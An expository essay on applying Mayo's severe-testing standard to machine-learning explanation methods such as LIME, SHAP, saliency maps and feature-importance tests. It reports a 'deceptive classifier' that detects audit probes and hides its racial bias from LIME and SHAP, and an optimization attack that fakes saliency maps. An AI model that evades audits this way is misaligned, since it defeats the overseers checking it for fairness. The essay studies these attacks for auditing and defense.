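# Error rates, uncertainty and severe testing for machine learning explanations

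## What it would mean to test an explanation severely

An explanation method takes a trained machine learning model and returns an account of why the model gives its outputs. People want such methods because many accurate models are opaque. A large neural network, for example, has no short rule that a doctor, a loan officer or a regulator could read and check. Google, Microsoft and IBM have released open-source software that produces explanations, but the software seldom reports how often they are wrong. In 2022 the philosopher and statistician David S. Watson argued that this omission leaves explanations below the standard that scientists apply to any other hypothesis. He took his statement of the standard from Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics who has worked since the 1980s on an account of evidence as severe testing.

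Watson's running example is a patient named Jack. A model trained on a lot of biomedical data diagnoses Jack with a rare disease, although he has no outward symptoms and does not match the usual profile. The treatment is aggressive and possibly dangerous. When his doctor asks the company that licenses the software for a reason, the company replies that the model is very accurate. But Jack wants to know what in his record produced the diagnosis. One way to find out is to change the record and rerun the model. If lowering the heart rate and changing nothing else removes the diagnosis, then heart rate made the difference to the model's output. Watson treats this as a causal claim, which can be tested.

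Two popular methods automate the inquiry. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many altered copies of one input, runs the model on each, and fits a weighted sum of the input variables to the outputs, with the copies nearest the original counting most. It returns a few variables, each with a positive or negative weight. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, which also produces a weighted sum but gives every input variable an importance value for the one prediction. For Jack, either method might put heart rate at the top with a large positive weight. If that weight were wrong, would anyone notice?

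### Mayo's principle and Watson's two conditions

Mayo's severity principle is that a claim has evidence only to the extent that it has survived a test well able to expose its flaws. She states it in a passage of her 2018 book, posted as *Excursion 1 Tour I (2nd Stop)* (2025). Another excerpt, *How My Book Begins* (2019), gives a weaker and purely negative version, which describes what she calls "bad evidence, no test". If a method was practically bound to produce data that agree with the claim, and had little chance of finding faults even where they exist, then the agreement is no evidence for the claim.

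She gives the everyday example of weighing herself before and after a trip to Britain. Three scales agree before she leaves. When she returns, all three show a gain of four or five pounds, and all three still respond correctly when she adds three one-pound books. She concludes that she has gained weight, because the scales had every opportunity to reveal a fault and revealed none. She adds that it would be odd to say the procedure rarely errs in the long run but provides no information about her weight today. Similarly, a method's good performance on the average patient gives Jack little reassurance if nothing in the procedure could have revealed a mistake in his own case.

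Watson put the principle into the vocabulary of classical hypothesis testing. A tester sets up a null hypothesis, often that some effect is absent, and an alternative. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a type I error, and failing to reject a false one is a type II error. Power is the probability that the test rejects the null hypothesis when the effect has some stated size, so it equals one minus the type II error rate at that size. Mayo stresses in *Tour I Power* (2019) that nobody can make sense of "the power" of a test without naming the effect, since a test has a different power against every possible effect. In Watson's formulation, a null hypothesis passes a severe test when two conditions hold:

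- (S1) The test statistic, a number that grows as the data depart from the null hypothesis, falls below a critical value that the tester derived from the tolerable type I error rate.
- (S2) Had the alternative been true, the statistic would very probably have reached or passed that critical value.

S1 alone is easy to meet, because a test too weak to detect anything meets it nearly every time. A made-up example shows how much S2 adds. Suppose the company claims that heart rate has no positive effect on the model's predictions for records near Jack's. An auditor takes Jack's record, varies the other entries slightly, raises the heart rate by a fixed amount and notes the change in the predicted probability of disease. Across repetitions, the changes have a standard deviation of 0.2. The auditor averages them and runs a one-sided test at the 5% level. The effect worth worrying about is 0.05,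 a rise of five percentage points.

With *n* perturbations the standard error of the average is 0.2/√*n*, and the critical value is 1.645 standard errors above zero.

| Perturbations | Standard error | Critical value | Power against an effect of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.063 | 0.104 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.033 | 0.80 |

An auditor who ran 10 perturbations and an auditor who ran 100 might both report "no effect found". If heart rate actually raised the prediction by 0.05, the first auditor would still report no effect four times in five, and the second would do so one time in five. The result is therefore fairly good evidence that the effect is smaller than 0.05 when it comes from the longer audit, but poor evidence when it comes from the shorter one. Even 100 perturbations have a power of little more than 5% against a true effect barely above zero, so the longer audit cannot establish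 that heart rate has no positive effect at all.

If the auditor cuts the type I error rate to 1%, the critical value rises to 0.047 and the power falls from 0.80 to about 0.57. Mayo describes this trade-off between the two error rates. The auditor can lower one without raising the other only by using more perturbations or less noisy ones.

### Mayo's own measure

Power is used to plan a test, and it does not distinguish an observed average of 0.03 from one of 0.001, because both are below 0.033. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2025) defends a measure called severity, which uses the observed result. For a claim that an effect exceeds some value, severity is the probability of a result no larger than the observed one if the effect were exactly that value.

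Suppose the 100 perturbations have an average effect of 0.05. This exceeds the critical value, so the auditor rejects the company's claim and then considers how large an effect the data support. If the true effect were 0.02, an average of 0.05 would be 1.5 standard errors above it, and 93% of audits would give a smaller average. The claim that the effect exceeds 0.02 therefore passes with a severity of about 0.93. The claim that it exceeds 0.04 has a severity of about 0.69, because the observed average is only half a standard error above 0.04. The severity falls to 0.5 for the claim that the effect exceeds 0.05, so reporting the observed average as a lower bound would overstate the finding.

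The template for this calculation is Mayo's example, in *First Look at N-P Methods as Severe Tests* (2025), of a plant that discharges water after an accident. A hundred readings of the water's temperature average 152 degrees, with a standard error of one degree. The claim that the mean temperature is above 150 degrees passes with severity 0.97, while the claim that it is above 153, which would be an emergency for the ecosystem, has severity 0.16.

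Severity also differs among results that fall short of rejection. Averages of 0.01 and 0.03 from 100 perturbations would both fail to reject the company's claim, and the power against 0.05 is 0.80 in both cases. But the claim "the effect is below 0.05" passes with severity 0.98 after the smaller average and 0.84 after the larger. These figures describe how well the test probed a claim, not the probability that the claim is true.

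They also hold only if the auditor didn't choose which result to report after seeing them all. An auditor who ran the same test on 20 inputs, none with any effect, would have about a 64% chance of at least one "significant" result if the tests were independent, and could then report that input alone. Mayo compares this to a Texan who shoots at the side of a barn and then paints a bull's-eye around the tightest cluster of holes.

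Watson thinks Bayesians could accept the standard too. He allows the probabilities to come from either sampling or posterior distributions, and notes that Bayesians also use thresholds when they make decisions. Mayo is more critical, at least of Bayes factors, which compare how probable the observed data are under two hypotheses. A Bayes factor is the same whether the analyst specified the hypothesis beforehand or searched for one that fitted. It can also make a claim look well supported when the claim is compared with a rival that fits the data badly. One white swan refutes "all swans are black" and so favours "90% of swans are white" by an infinite factor, though it hardly tests the 90% figure. Mayo recommends reporting severity alongside the Bayes factor. Watson seems right about Bayesians who are willing to ask how often their procedure would mislead them, but not about those who think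 that question stops mattering once the data are in.

### What LIME and SHAP leave out

Watson found that the popular methods do almost nothing to meet this standard. They give no error rates for the weights they return, and they don't specify the region around the input where those weights hold. He named some exceptions, including tests of feature importance, but called them scandalously few.

An ordinary linear regression comes with standard errors, and an analyst can estimate its statistical power by simulation. The textbook formulas don't readily apply to LIME and SHAP, which sample in unusual ways, weight the samples by distance and penalize complicated answers. Resampling (the bootstrap) could replace a formula, though Watson worried that it would make the methods much slower. This seems less of a problem for LIME than he suggested. The slow part is usually running the model, which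 took Ribeiro and colleagues about ten minutes for one explanation of an image classifier, and an analyst can resample the stored outputs without running the model again.

The missing region is the more serious gap. Watson borrowed his illustration from an appendix to *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), a law journal article by Sandra Wachter and colleagues. They drew one wavy score curve several times, each time fitting a straight line around the same point over a narrower or wider window. Depending on the window, the line rises, falls or lies flat. They then supposed somebody wanted a score of −10 or less. The line that matches the curve best at the point itself gives an input of −2.5, where the true score is 91.5. The flat lines imply that no input will achieve the target, and another line gives an input near 0.9, which is a local peak. An input of 2.15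 would have worked.

A simple example shows how the sign can flip. Suppose the model's score depends on a single input as *x* − *x*³, Jack is at *x* = 0, and we fit a least-squares line to inputs spread evenly between −*w* and *w*. The slope of that line is 1 − 0.6*w*². It is 0.85 when *w* = 0.5, so the input seems to push the score up, but −1.4 when *w* = 2, so the input seems to push it down. LIME has a similar setting, the width that controls how fast an altered copy loses weight with distance.

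Standard errors do not help here. With a million queries, both slopes would have standard errors close to zero, and the analyst would have two very precise explanations that contradict each other. Each correctly describes the best line over its own window. The problem is using a line at all, and a standard error measures only how precisely the analyst has estimated the best line. Watson suggests plotting each weight, with its standard error, against the size of the window. If the weight varies widely, the user should treat the explanation with caution or drop it. Ribeiro and colleagues recognized the problem in 2016. They conceded that for a strongly curved model there may be no faithful linear explanation even close to the input, and noted that LIME could estimate its own fit and show it to the user. They left this to future work because linear explanations did well in their experiments.

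### Four ways for an explanation to be wrong

The severity of 0.93 in the heart rate example accounts only for sampling noise. It helps to distinguish four sources of error because a remedy for one may not reduce the others.

Estimation error is the gap between the number an analyst reports and the number that unlimited data would give. More queries to the model reduce part of it. Using 10,000 perturbations instead of 100 would cut the auditor's standard error from 0.02 to 0.002. But the auditor also had to estimate, from a finite set of patient records, how the other entries vary among patients like Jack. If those records are few or unrepresentative, extra queries give a more precise answer about the wrong neighbourhood. The model was also trained on only one dataset. If the claim is about what such data support in general, rather than about this one model, the auditor would need to retrain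 on fresh samples to see how much the effect changes.

The fault in the example of the two slopes is misfit. A linear explanation is too simple for a curved model, and making more queries will not correct the mismatch.

Sometimes several explanations fit equally well. If two inputs always move together in the records, a linear fit to realistic data can divide the weight between them in any proportion with the same accuracy, so choosing one division requires a further assumption. If the inputs are race and postal code, a company could attribute the effect of race, the forbidden variable, to postal code, the permitted one.

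Finally, a method may measure something other than what its user claims. Jack could easily take "heart rate mattered" as a fact about his illness, but the auditor's test is about the model, which may use heart rate as a proxy for some biological process that nobody recorded. A saliency map, which colours the pixels that supposedly mattered to an image classifier, has a related fault if it looks the same after the classifier's weights are randomized. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024) traces many such errors to explanations that have no clear interpretation. It compares them with the p-value, which has a clear interpretation but which people still misread as the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

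Mayo gives a similar list for statistics in general: mistaking noise for a real effect, inferring too large an effect, violating the assumptions of the statistical model, and wrongly linking a measurement to a substantive claim. Her list has no separate entry for rival explanations that fit equally well. This omission matters more for machine learning models, which have many overlapping inputs, than for the temperature of a pond.

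### Mayo's response, and the rival answers

Mayo discussed the dispute over explanations in a March 2022 blog post, *The AI/ML Wars*. She quotes Watson's complaint about error rates, describes herself as an outsider and declines to take a side, "at least not yet". She would prefer techniques that probe both the model and the explanation, test their assumptions and help people contest decisions, and she offers "probative AI" as a possible name for them. LIME and similar methods instead build a simple imitation of the black box, and even a faithful imitation would not give anyone the means to repair a faulty model.

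She argues that some fairness audits had no chance of uncovering bias in the model they examined, so a clean result from one cannot support the claim that the model is fair. The weak severity requirement rules out that inference. Such an audit has zero power to detect bias, whereas the test run by the auditor with 10 perturbations had a power of 0.20. Watson cites a demonstration of the danger from 2020, in which Slack and colleagues used criminal recidivism data to build a racist classifier that passed fairness audits by both LIME and SHAP.

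The post describes two other answers, both from critics who would do without such explanations for high-stakes decisions. Babic and colleagues, writing in *Science* in 2021, called after-the-fact explanations of medical AI "fool's gold" and urged regulators to demand well-designed clinical trials instead, at least for riskier devices. Ghassemi and colleagues argued in a *Lancet* journal the same year that doctors rightly trust acetaminophen because of randomized trials, even though how it works is still disputed. Mayo supports trials where they are feasible, since random assignment blocks confounding and gives error probabilities a clear meaning. She objects to making them the only alternative, because their use is highly restricted. Trials also do not explain individual decisions. A trial of Jack's diagnostic system could show that patients do better when doctors use it, but Jack would still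 not know whether his heart rate had decided his case.

In 2018, Cynthia Rudin proposed that people stop explaining black boxes and use models they can read directly. She suggested a rule against deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs as well. This eliminates one source of error, since an explanation cannot misrepresent the model if it is the model. Mayo doubts that it solves the remaining problems. She thinks Rudin's examples of harm, such as wrongly denied parole, look like failures of the black boxes themselves, which are often secret for commercial reasons, and she does not see that a readable model comes with error rates of its own. A reader commenting on the post added that decision trees are easy to follow but do not replicate from one data set to the next, which makes it awkward to offer a tree as the justification for a decision.

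## Saliency maps and the randomization test

The simplest saliency map comes from a gradient. An image classifier computes a score for each class, such as "trailer truck". Software computes the derivative of the predicted class's score with respect to each pixel, which is the rate at which the score would change if that pixel alone became slightly brighter. The size of each derivative sets the brightness of that pixel in the map. If the model were a weighted sum, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, the map would show the sizes of the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and would be the same for every image. A deep network is nonlinear, so the gradient computed at one image may not apply to another.

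Several popular methods modify this procedure. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline, typically a black image, to the real image, and multiplies the result by the difference between the two. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as the derivative passes back through the network, which produces crisper pictures. Grad-CAM uses the network's last convolutional layer and highlights coarse regions of the image.

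### Same prediction, different map

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, looked for changes to an image that would alter its saliency map without being visible to a person or changing the predicted label. They took 512 photographs that a network had classified correctly and let each pixel value move by at most 8 units. Even random changes of that size left, on average, less than 30% of the 1,000 most salient pixels in the top 1,000. Changes optimized to disturb the map altered it much more. In one example, the area highlighted in a photograph of a trailer truck moved to the cloud above the truck.

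Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can also choose what the new map will look like. They drew pairs of photographs at random and used the map of one as a target for the other. A few thousand steps of gradient descent then altered the second photograph, *x*, into a version *x*′ that made this quantity small:

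‖*h*(*x*′) − *h*ₜ‖² + γ‖*g*(*x*′) − *g*(*x*)‖²

Here *h* is the map, *h*ₜ is the target map, *g* is the network's output, and γ sets how strongly the procedure keeps that output from changing. The procedure could give a photograph of a dog the map of a cat. The experiment covered 100 images for each of six explanation methods. The classification never changed, and the median change in the output was around 0.001.

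A toy model shows how this can happen. Suppose the score is the larger of two pixel values. At (1.001, 1.000) the gradient is (1, 0), so only the first pixel matters. At (1.000, 1.001) the score is the same, but the gradient is (0, 1), so only the second pixel matters. Networks built from piecewise-linear units have many points where the gradient jumps like this. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore computed the maps from a smoothed copy of the network, which largely restored the original explanations.

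Ghorbani and colleagues partly defended the methods, arguing that both maps correctly show the gradient at their own image, so the fragility is in the network. That seems right, but an accurate gradient doesn't help a doctor who mistakes the bright region for the reason for a diagnosis and plans a biopsy there.

### Randomizing the network

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared saliency maps for the same image before and after randomizing the network's learned weights. The randomized networks served as null models. If a map reflects what the network learned, it should change a lot when the weights are randomized.

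The best-known version of the test starts with Inception v3, a standard photograph classifier, replaces the weights nearest the output with random numbers, and recomputes the map. It then randomizes the next block as well, continuing through 17 stages until no learned weights remain. Another version randomizes one layer at a time, leaving the others as trained.

A separate test shuffled the training labels instead of randomizing the weights, so that an image of a 0 might be labeled 7. The network trained on these labels memorized them, reaching more than 95% accuracy on the training images but doing no better than guessing on new ones. If a method gives the same map for this network as for one trained on the true labels, the map cannot reflect any real relationship between images and labels.

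They compared maps using Spearman's rank correlation between pixel values, both with and without their signs. They also used SSIM, which measures how similar two pictures are patch by patch, and a correlation between summaries of the edges in each map.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation's map by Grad-CAM's. Their maps hardly changed even when the whole network was random. Integrated gradients had mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks had been randomized, and the rank correlation between the original and new maps stayed high when computed on absolute values, but it fell to zero almost at once when signs were included. Integrated gradients multiplies a gradient by the image, so the image remains recognizable even when the gradient is random.

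Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness and uses neither a model nor training data. Its output closely resembled several of the saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation. So a viewer who sees the outline of a bird in a saliency map may conclude that the network "looked at the bird" when the map only shows edges in the image.

### Does a failure condemn the method?

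Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of images alone could make a method fail the test. In a standard set of handwritten digits, each picture contains only a digit. A correct map highlights the digit, but the map of an untrained network that responds to any pen stroke may highlight it too. The method then fails because the two maps agree, even though it is not at fault.

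They designed tasks on which the maps for trained and untrained networks ought to differ. In one, they deleted the bottom half of the digit in half the images and trained a network to detect the deletion. In another, they joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and made the label depend only on the espresso. Guided backpropagation now gave clearly different maps for trained and untrained networks, and for the trained network it highlighted only the espresso. The evidence consists of example maps rather than similarity scores. These examples refute the claim that guided backpropagation always ignores the weights, but they don't show how often it does so on ordinary photographs.

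Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, ran the weight test on 15 images and found that the outcome depended more on the detector than on the explanation method. For example, guided backpropagation discards negative values at certain units. One detector had none of these units, so guided backpropagation behaved like the plain gradient on that detector.

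Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, objected to ranking methods by their similarity scores. Two unrelated patches of noise have zero covariance, which pushes SSIM close to its minimum. A "map" of fresh random noise would therefore get an excellent score. Plain gradients in deep networks look rather like noise, which may partly explain their success.

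They also showed that a faithful map should not change completely. Top-down randomization leaves the lower layers intact until late in the process, so if those layers do not respond to a patch of lake, no random weights above them can make the output depend on it. Strong signals also tend to stay dominant. Suppose there are two equally large groups of signals, one ten times as strong as the other, and every signal gets a random weight. By their theorem, when the strong group's total is positive, the weak group's total exceeds it only about 3% of the time.

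Binder and colleagues covered the most salient regions with blurred patches and measured the drop in the network's confidence. Guided backpropagation did much better than the plain gradient, the reverse of their order under randomization. They concluded that the randomization test should serve only as a pass-or-fail check of whether randomization has any effect. They also sketched two possible repairs, one of which was to score only the pixels to which the lower layers respond, and Hedström and colleagues have since proposed repaired versions of the test.

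### What the test is severe against

The randomization test is a severe test, in Watson's sense, for one fault, which is ignoring the model's weights. A method with this fault, such as an edge detector, has almost no chance of producing a different map when the weights change, so it would almost certainly fail.

The randomization test has little power to detect faults other than insensitivity to the model's weights. A method would pass even if it reliably highlighted the wrong pixels, as long as those pixels differed for each set of weights. The test also gives no error rate for a single map. Adebayo and colleagues took the idea from statistical randomization tests but set no critical value for how similar two maps may be.

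An analyst could give the randomization test an error rate by making 99 random networks and checking whether the trained network's map is the most unusual of the 100. Under the null hypothesis that the trained network's map is just another draw from the same process, it would be the most unusual only 1% of the time. The test would catch a method that returns noise as well as one that returns edges. But rejecting the null would show only that training affected the map. The analyst would still not know whether the bright pixels drove the prediction.

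### A theorem about error rates

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) put error rates on attributions in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, later published in *PNAS*. They fix an input, one of its features, and a small range around the feature's current value. The null hypothesis is that the model behaves in one way over this range, for example that its output rises with the feature. The alternative is that it behaves in another way, for example that its output falls. The user sees only the attribution and must decide whether to reject the null hypothesis.

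Specificity is one minus the type I error rate, and sensitivity is another name for power. Each is the worst case over all models that fit the relevant hypothesis.

The theorem covers attribution methods with two properties:

- A method is *complete* if the attributions add up to the model's output for this input minus its average output over a baseline, such as a black image or the training data.
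- A method is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution is what it would get from its own function alone.

For any such method, and any way of using its output,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Random guessing achieves this bound. If a user holds the type I error rate to 5%, their worst-case power is at most 5%, which they could match by rejecting at random 5% of the time without looking at the attribution. The result assumes that the model could be any function in a fairly rich class, a condition neural networks satisfy, and that the baseline extends outside the small range.

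Integrated gradients adds up the changes in output along a path from the baseline to the input, so under mild smoothness conditions its attributions sum to the total change. SHAP switches features from baseline values to real ones in every possible order and averages the change that each causes, and these averages also sum to the total. If the features don't interact, each one's contribution is the same whatever values the others take, so both methods are also linear. The proof covers the commonly used version of SHAP, which fills in missing features independently of the known ones.

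But completeness makes the attribution depend on the baseline, which may be far from the current input. Consider two models with a single input, a baseline of 0 and a current value of 1. Model A's output rises steadily from 0 to 1. Model B's output rises from 0 to 1.5 as the input goes from 0 to 0.75, then falls, passing through 1 when the input is 1. Completeness forces the attribution to be 1 in both cases, even though a small increase in the input raises A's output and lowers B's.

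The theorem is about worst cases, and trained networks may seldom resemble Model B, so it doesn't establish how often SHAP misleads anyone. Bilodeau and colleagues also studied a simple family of curves, *ax*ⁿ − *x* with *a* drawn from a normal distribution, and proved that under mild conditions the attribution has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of eight real datasets and tried to tell from the attributions whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost every experiment. The plain gradient and LIME, which the theorem does not cover, sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images every method was near chance, but those tests concerned single pixels, and people usually read a saliency map by region.

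The analyst can instead choose a specific question and test the model directly, as the auditor did by changing Jack's heart rate and rerunning the software. To find out whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a diagnosis, the analyst can vary the watermark's pixels at random and reject "no effect" if the output changes enough in any trial. This works if there is a known limit on how fast the output can change, since otherwise the trials could miss a narrow spike. The same assumption does not fix the problem with SHAP or integrated gradients. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated that testing ten pixels this way with about 20,000 runs would give perfect specificity and over 90% sensitivity to a 1% change in output. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so nobody could check a whole photograph this way.

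### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the randomization test to justify their maps, and sometimes draw conclusions it can't support. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports low similarity after randomization and infers that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) adds deletion and insertion tests, which remove or restore the most salient regions and track the network's confidence. Its sharper maps, drawn tightly around the fingers, were less faithful because the network used the whole hand.

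Deletion tests also have a weakness, because the analyst must replace whatever is removed. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared four ways of replacing it for a network that classifies breast MRI scans. They deleted patches in order of saliency and measured the area under the confidence curve, where a lower area means confidence fell faster. "Attention masking" makes the network skip a patch.

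| Replacement for deleted patches | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 |
| Scan's minimum intensity | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

The two best methods barely beat a random order with black patches, where the 95% intervals overlap, but beat it easily with attention masking. The likely reason is that the black value was far outside the range of values in the scans, so the network's confidence fell sharply regardless of which patches were replaced first. Poolpol and colleagues stress that the ranking of methods changes with the replacement, but the gaps between these two are well within the intervals, so their data hardly establish which is better. The replacement has a larger effect on whether the test can distinguish a good map from a random one.

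The study tested only one network on one task, and the network's accuracy was only 57%. The intervals are for averages over 116 test scans, so they give no margin of error for any one patient's map. For scans without a lesion, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout scored about equally well but highlighted noticeably different regions, so the scores gave no reason to believe one map over the other.

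## Feature importance with intervals and p-values

LIME and SHAP sample altered copies of an input at random, so two runs on the same patient can return different weights. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, put an interval around each weight to show how much of it could be sampling noise. They model the black box's output for an altered copy *z* as

*f*(*z*) = φ·*z* + ε

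Here φ is the list of weights and ε is a normally distributed error. The error has a smaller variance for copies close to the original input, so those copies count for more. Bayesian regression then gives a range of plausible values for each weight, centred on the weight that LIME or SHAP would give. The two versions are called BayesLIME and BayesSHAP.

For one defendant in COMPAS, a set of criminal justice records, the intervals from 100 copies overlapped so much that no variable was clearly the most important. With 2,000 copies, the intervals narrowed and sex ranked first. Halving an interval's width takes about four times as many copies, and the number needed for a given width varies a lot between inputs. For images of a handwritten 4, it ranged from 200 to 5,000 for even the loosest target. A fixed default number of copies will therefore give some users much less precise explanations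 than others.

Slack and colleagues checked the intervals by computing them from 100 copies and counting how often a 95% interval contained the true weight. Depending on the dataset, BayesLIME's intervals contained it 91.4% to 97.2% of the time, and BayesSHAP's 87.9% to 98.4%. On its worst dataset, BayesSHAP therefore missed the true weight about 12% of the time instead of 5%.

But the "true" weight in this test was the weight that the same method gave with 10,000 copies. The test shows that the intervals predict where LIME or SHAP would settle after a long run. It cannot detect a badly chosen window around the input, because the short and long runs use the same window. As in the example of the two slopes, the intervals can be very narrow around a bad linear fit. BayesLIME reports the size of ε separately, which gives some warning of a bad fit. Neither the intervals nor ε accounts for the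 choice of training data or for overlapping inputs.

### The deceptive classifier

Slack and colleagues built a racist classifier to pass LIME and SHAP audits. Both methods base their weights on the classifier's outputs for altered copies of a record, many of which look unlike any real record. The classifier first predicted whether a record was real or synthetic, then used race to classify real defendants and a harmless variable to classify the copies. LIME and SHAP therefore reported the harmless variable.

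An audit like this has almost no chance of finding the fault, and using more copies would only narrow the interval around the wrong answer. Slack and colleagues concede that BayesLIME and BayesSHAP are probably vulnerable to the same attack if they sample in the same way. The auditor could instead run the classifier on real records and compare how often it labels black and white defendants high-risk, a much simpler test that would have caught the fault.

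Sebastian Bordt and colleagues recommend this kind of direct measurement in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*. They define an explanation as a statistic of a function, meaning a procedure that takes a model, a distribution of inputs and sometimes one particular input, and returns a few numbers. LIME and SHAP fit this definition, as do a model's error rate and the standard measures of fairness. If a statistic for fairness exists, an auditor should compute it rather than infer fairness from a SHAP value of zero.

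Bordt et al. also argue that a statistic needs an interpretation, meaning a clear link to a question people actually have. The error rate has such a link, but in their view attributions mostly don't, because different methods give very different answers to "which features mattered?" and so can't all be measuring the same thing. Ghidini (2024), in *Statistics and explainability*, similarly argues that an analyst has to say what quantity an explanation estimates before anyone can ask whether the estimate converges or put a confidence interval around it. BayesLIME meets Ghidini's requirement, since the best linear fit over a fixed window is a definite number, but it doesn't meet Bordt's because it's still unclear what a doctor should conclude from that number.

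### Two null hypotheses

Importance across many cases is easier to pin down, although the word still covers at least two questions. Watson and Wright (2019), in *Testing Conditional Independence in Supervised Learning Algorithms*, separate two null hypotheses about a variable:

- The *marginal* null: the variable is independent of everything else, both the outcome and the other variables.
- The *conditional* null: the variable is independent of the outcome once we know the other variables.

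The marginal null is false whenever the variable is correlated with any other input, even if the variable is unrelated to the outcome. We may therefore learn little about the outcome from rejecting it. Rejecting the conditional null means that the variable carries information about the outcome that the other inputs don't.

Watson later matched marginal and conditional methods to different purposes. An auditor wants to know what a model responds to, so it makes sense to change one input and leave the rest alone, as marginal methods do. A scientist studying a disease needs conditional methods, because in a real body heart rate doesn't change while everything else stays fixed. In Watson's view, neither approach is better than the other, and much of the dispute between their supporters comes from asking different questions.

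The best-known marginal method is permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced for random forests in 2001. The analyst shuffles one column of the data, so that each patient gets some other patient's heart rate, and measures how much the model's error rises:

importance = Σ [ *L*(*y*, *f*(shuffled *x*)) − *L*(*y*, *f*(*x*)) ]

The sum runs over all cases, and *L* is the loss, a measure of how wrong a prediction is. The calculation takes little computation and works for any model.

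Permutation importance can be misleading when variables are correlated. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that includes both sex and pregnancy status. Shuffling pregnancy status produces pregnant men about as often as pregnant women. The training data contain no pregnant men, so the model's predictions for them depend on how it extrapolates, and if those predictions are far off, pregnancy status looks important.

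They measured the error on simulated data where they knew the right answer. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten variables plus a little noise. Five variables had a weight of 1, and two of these had a correlation of 0.9 with each other. Random forests and neural networks ranked the correlated pair above the other three, and often above a variable with a weight of 1.2. Linear regression kept the correct order because a linear model extrapolates correctly when the true relationship is linear. The error therefore requires both correlated variables and a flexible model, a very common combination.

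Watson's division of labour mostly still holds. How the model responds to records of pregnant men is a fact about the model, and an engineer looking for bugs may want to know it. But an auditor who suspects the developer of cheating should worry, because the deceptive classifier learned to detect unrealistic records. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) proposes three ways to restrict the shuffling to produce fewer impossible cases, such as retired children. The restricted versions were much better at finding the variables that had generated the data.

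### Leaving a variable out

Another way to avoid impossible patients is to retrain the model without the variable. Lei and colleagues proposed leave-one-covariate-out inference, or LOCO, in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016). It works as follows:

1. Split the data at random into two halves.
2. Train a model *f* on the first half, then train it again without variable *j* to get *f*₋ⱼ.
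3. For each case in the second half, compute the extra error from losing the variable: Δ = |*y* − *f*₋ⱼ(*x*)| − |*y* − *f*(*x*)|.
4. Average these differences over the *m* held-out cases. With standard deviation *s*, the 95% interval is the average ± 1.96 *s*/√*m*.

Suppose we want to know whether salt intake helps a model predict blood pressure. On 400 held-out patients, removing salt intake raises the error by 0.8 points on average, with a standard deviation of 8. The standard error is 8/√400 = 0.4, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.02 to 1.58 and barely excludes zero. On Mayo's measure, the claim that salt intake reduces the error at all passes with severity 0.98, and the claim that it reduces the error by more than 0.5 points passes with severity 0.77.

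With the same numbers, a one-sided test at the 5% level rejects when the average exceeds 0.66. If the true effect were 0.4, the test would detect it only about 26% of the time. Raising the power to 80% would take roughly 2,500 held-out patients.

The interval for the average requires a large sample and errors that aren't too extreme. For the median of Δ, Lei and colleagues use a sign test, which counts how often removing the variable made the prediction worse. The test is valid at any sample size under almost no assumptions. *Bootstrapping and Sample Splitting For High-Dimensional, Assumption-Free Inference* (2016) likewise finds that inference for the median needs weaker assumptions than inference for the mean.

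LOCO can rely on such weak assumptions because it only compares two particular trained models. A different training half would give two different models, and the result also depends on the algorithm. For example, if the data contain both salt intake and its cube, salt intake adds no information given the cube, so the conditional null is true. But a linear regression will predict worse with only the cube, so LOCO will correctly show that salt intake is important for this algorithm.

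### The near-duplicate problem

Now suppose the hospital adds a urine sodium test that tracks salt intake almost exactly. If we remove salt intake and retrain the model, it uses urine sodium and predicts nearly as well as before.

The size of the effect is easy to calculate with squared error. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) notes that LOCO is then, up to scaling, a nonparametric version of R², the share of variance that a regression explains. Suppose blood pressure equals salt intake plus noise, where salt intake is normally distributed with variance 1. If the model doesn't include the urine test, removing salt intake raises the mean squared error by 1. If the model does include it, and the test equals salt intake plus an independent measurement error with variance 0.01, removing salt intake raises the mean squared error by only 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099, so its importance falls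 by 99%. The urine test has no importance, because it adds nothing once salt intake is known. Yet removing both would still raise the error by 1.

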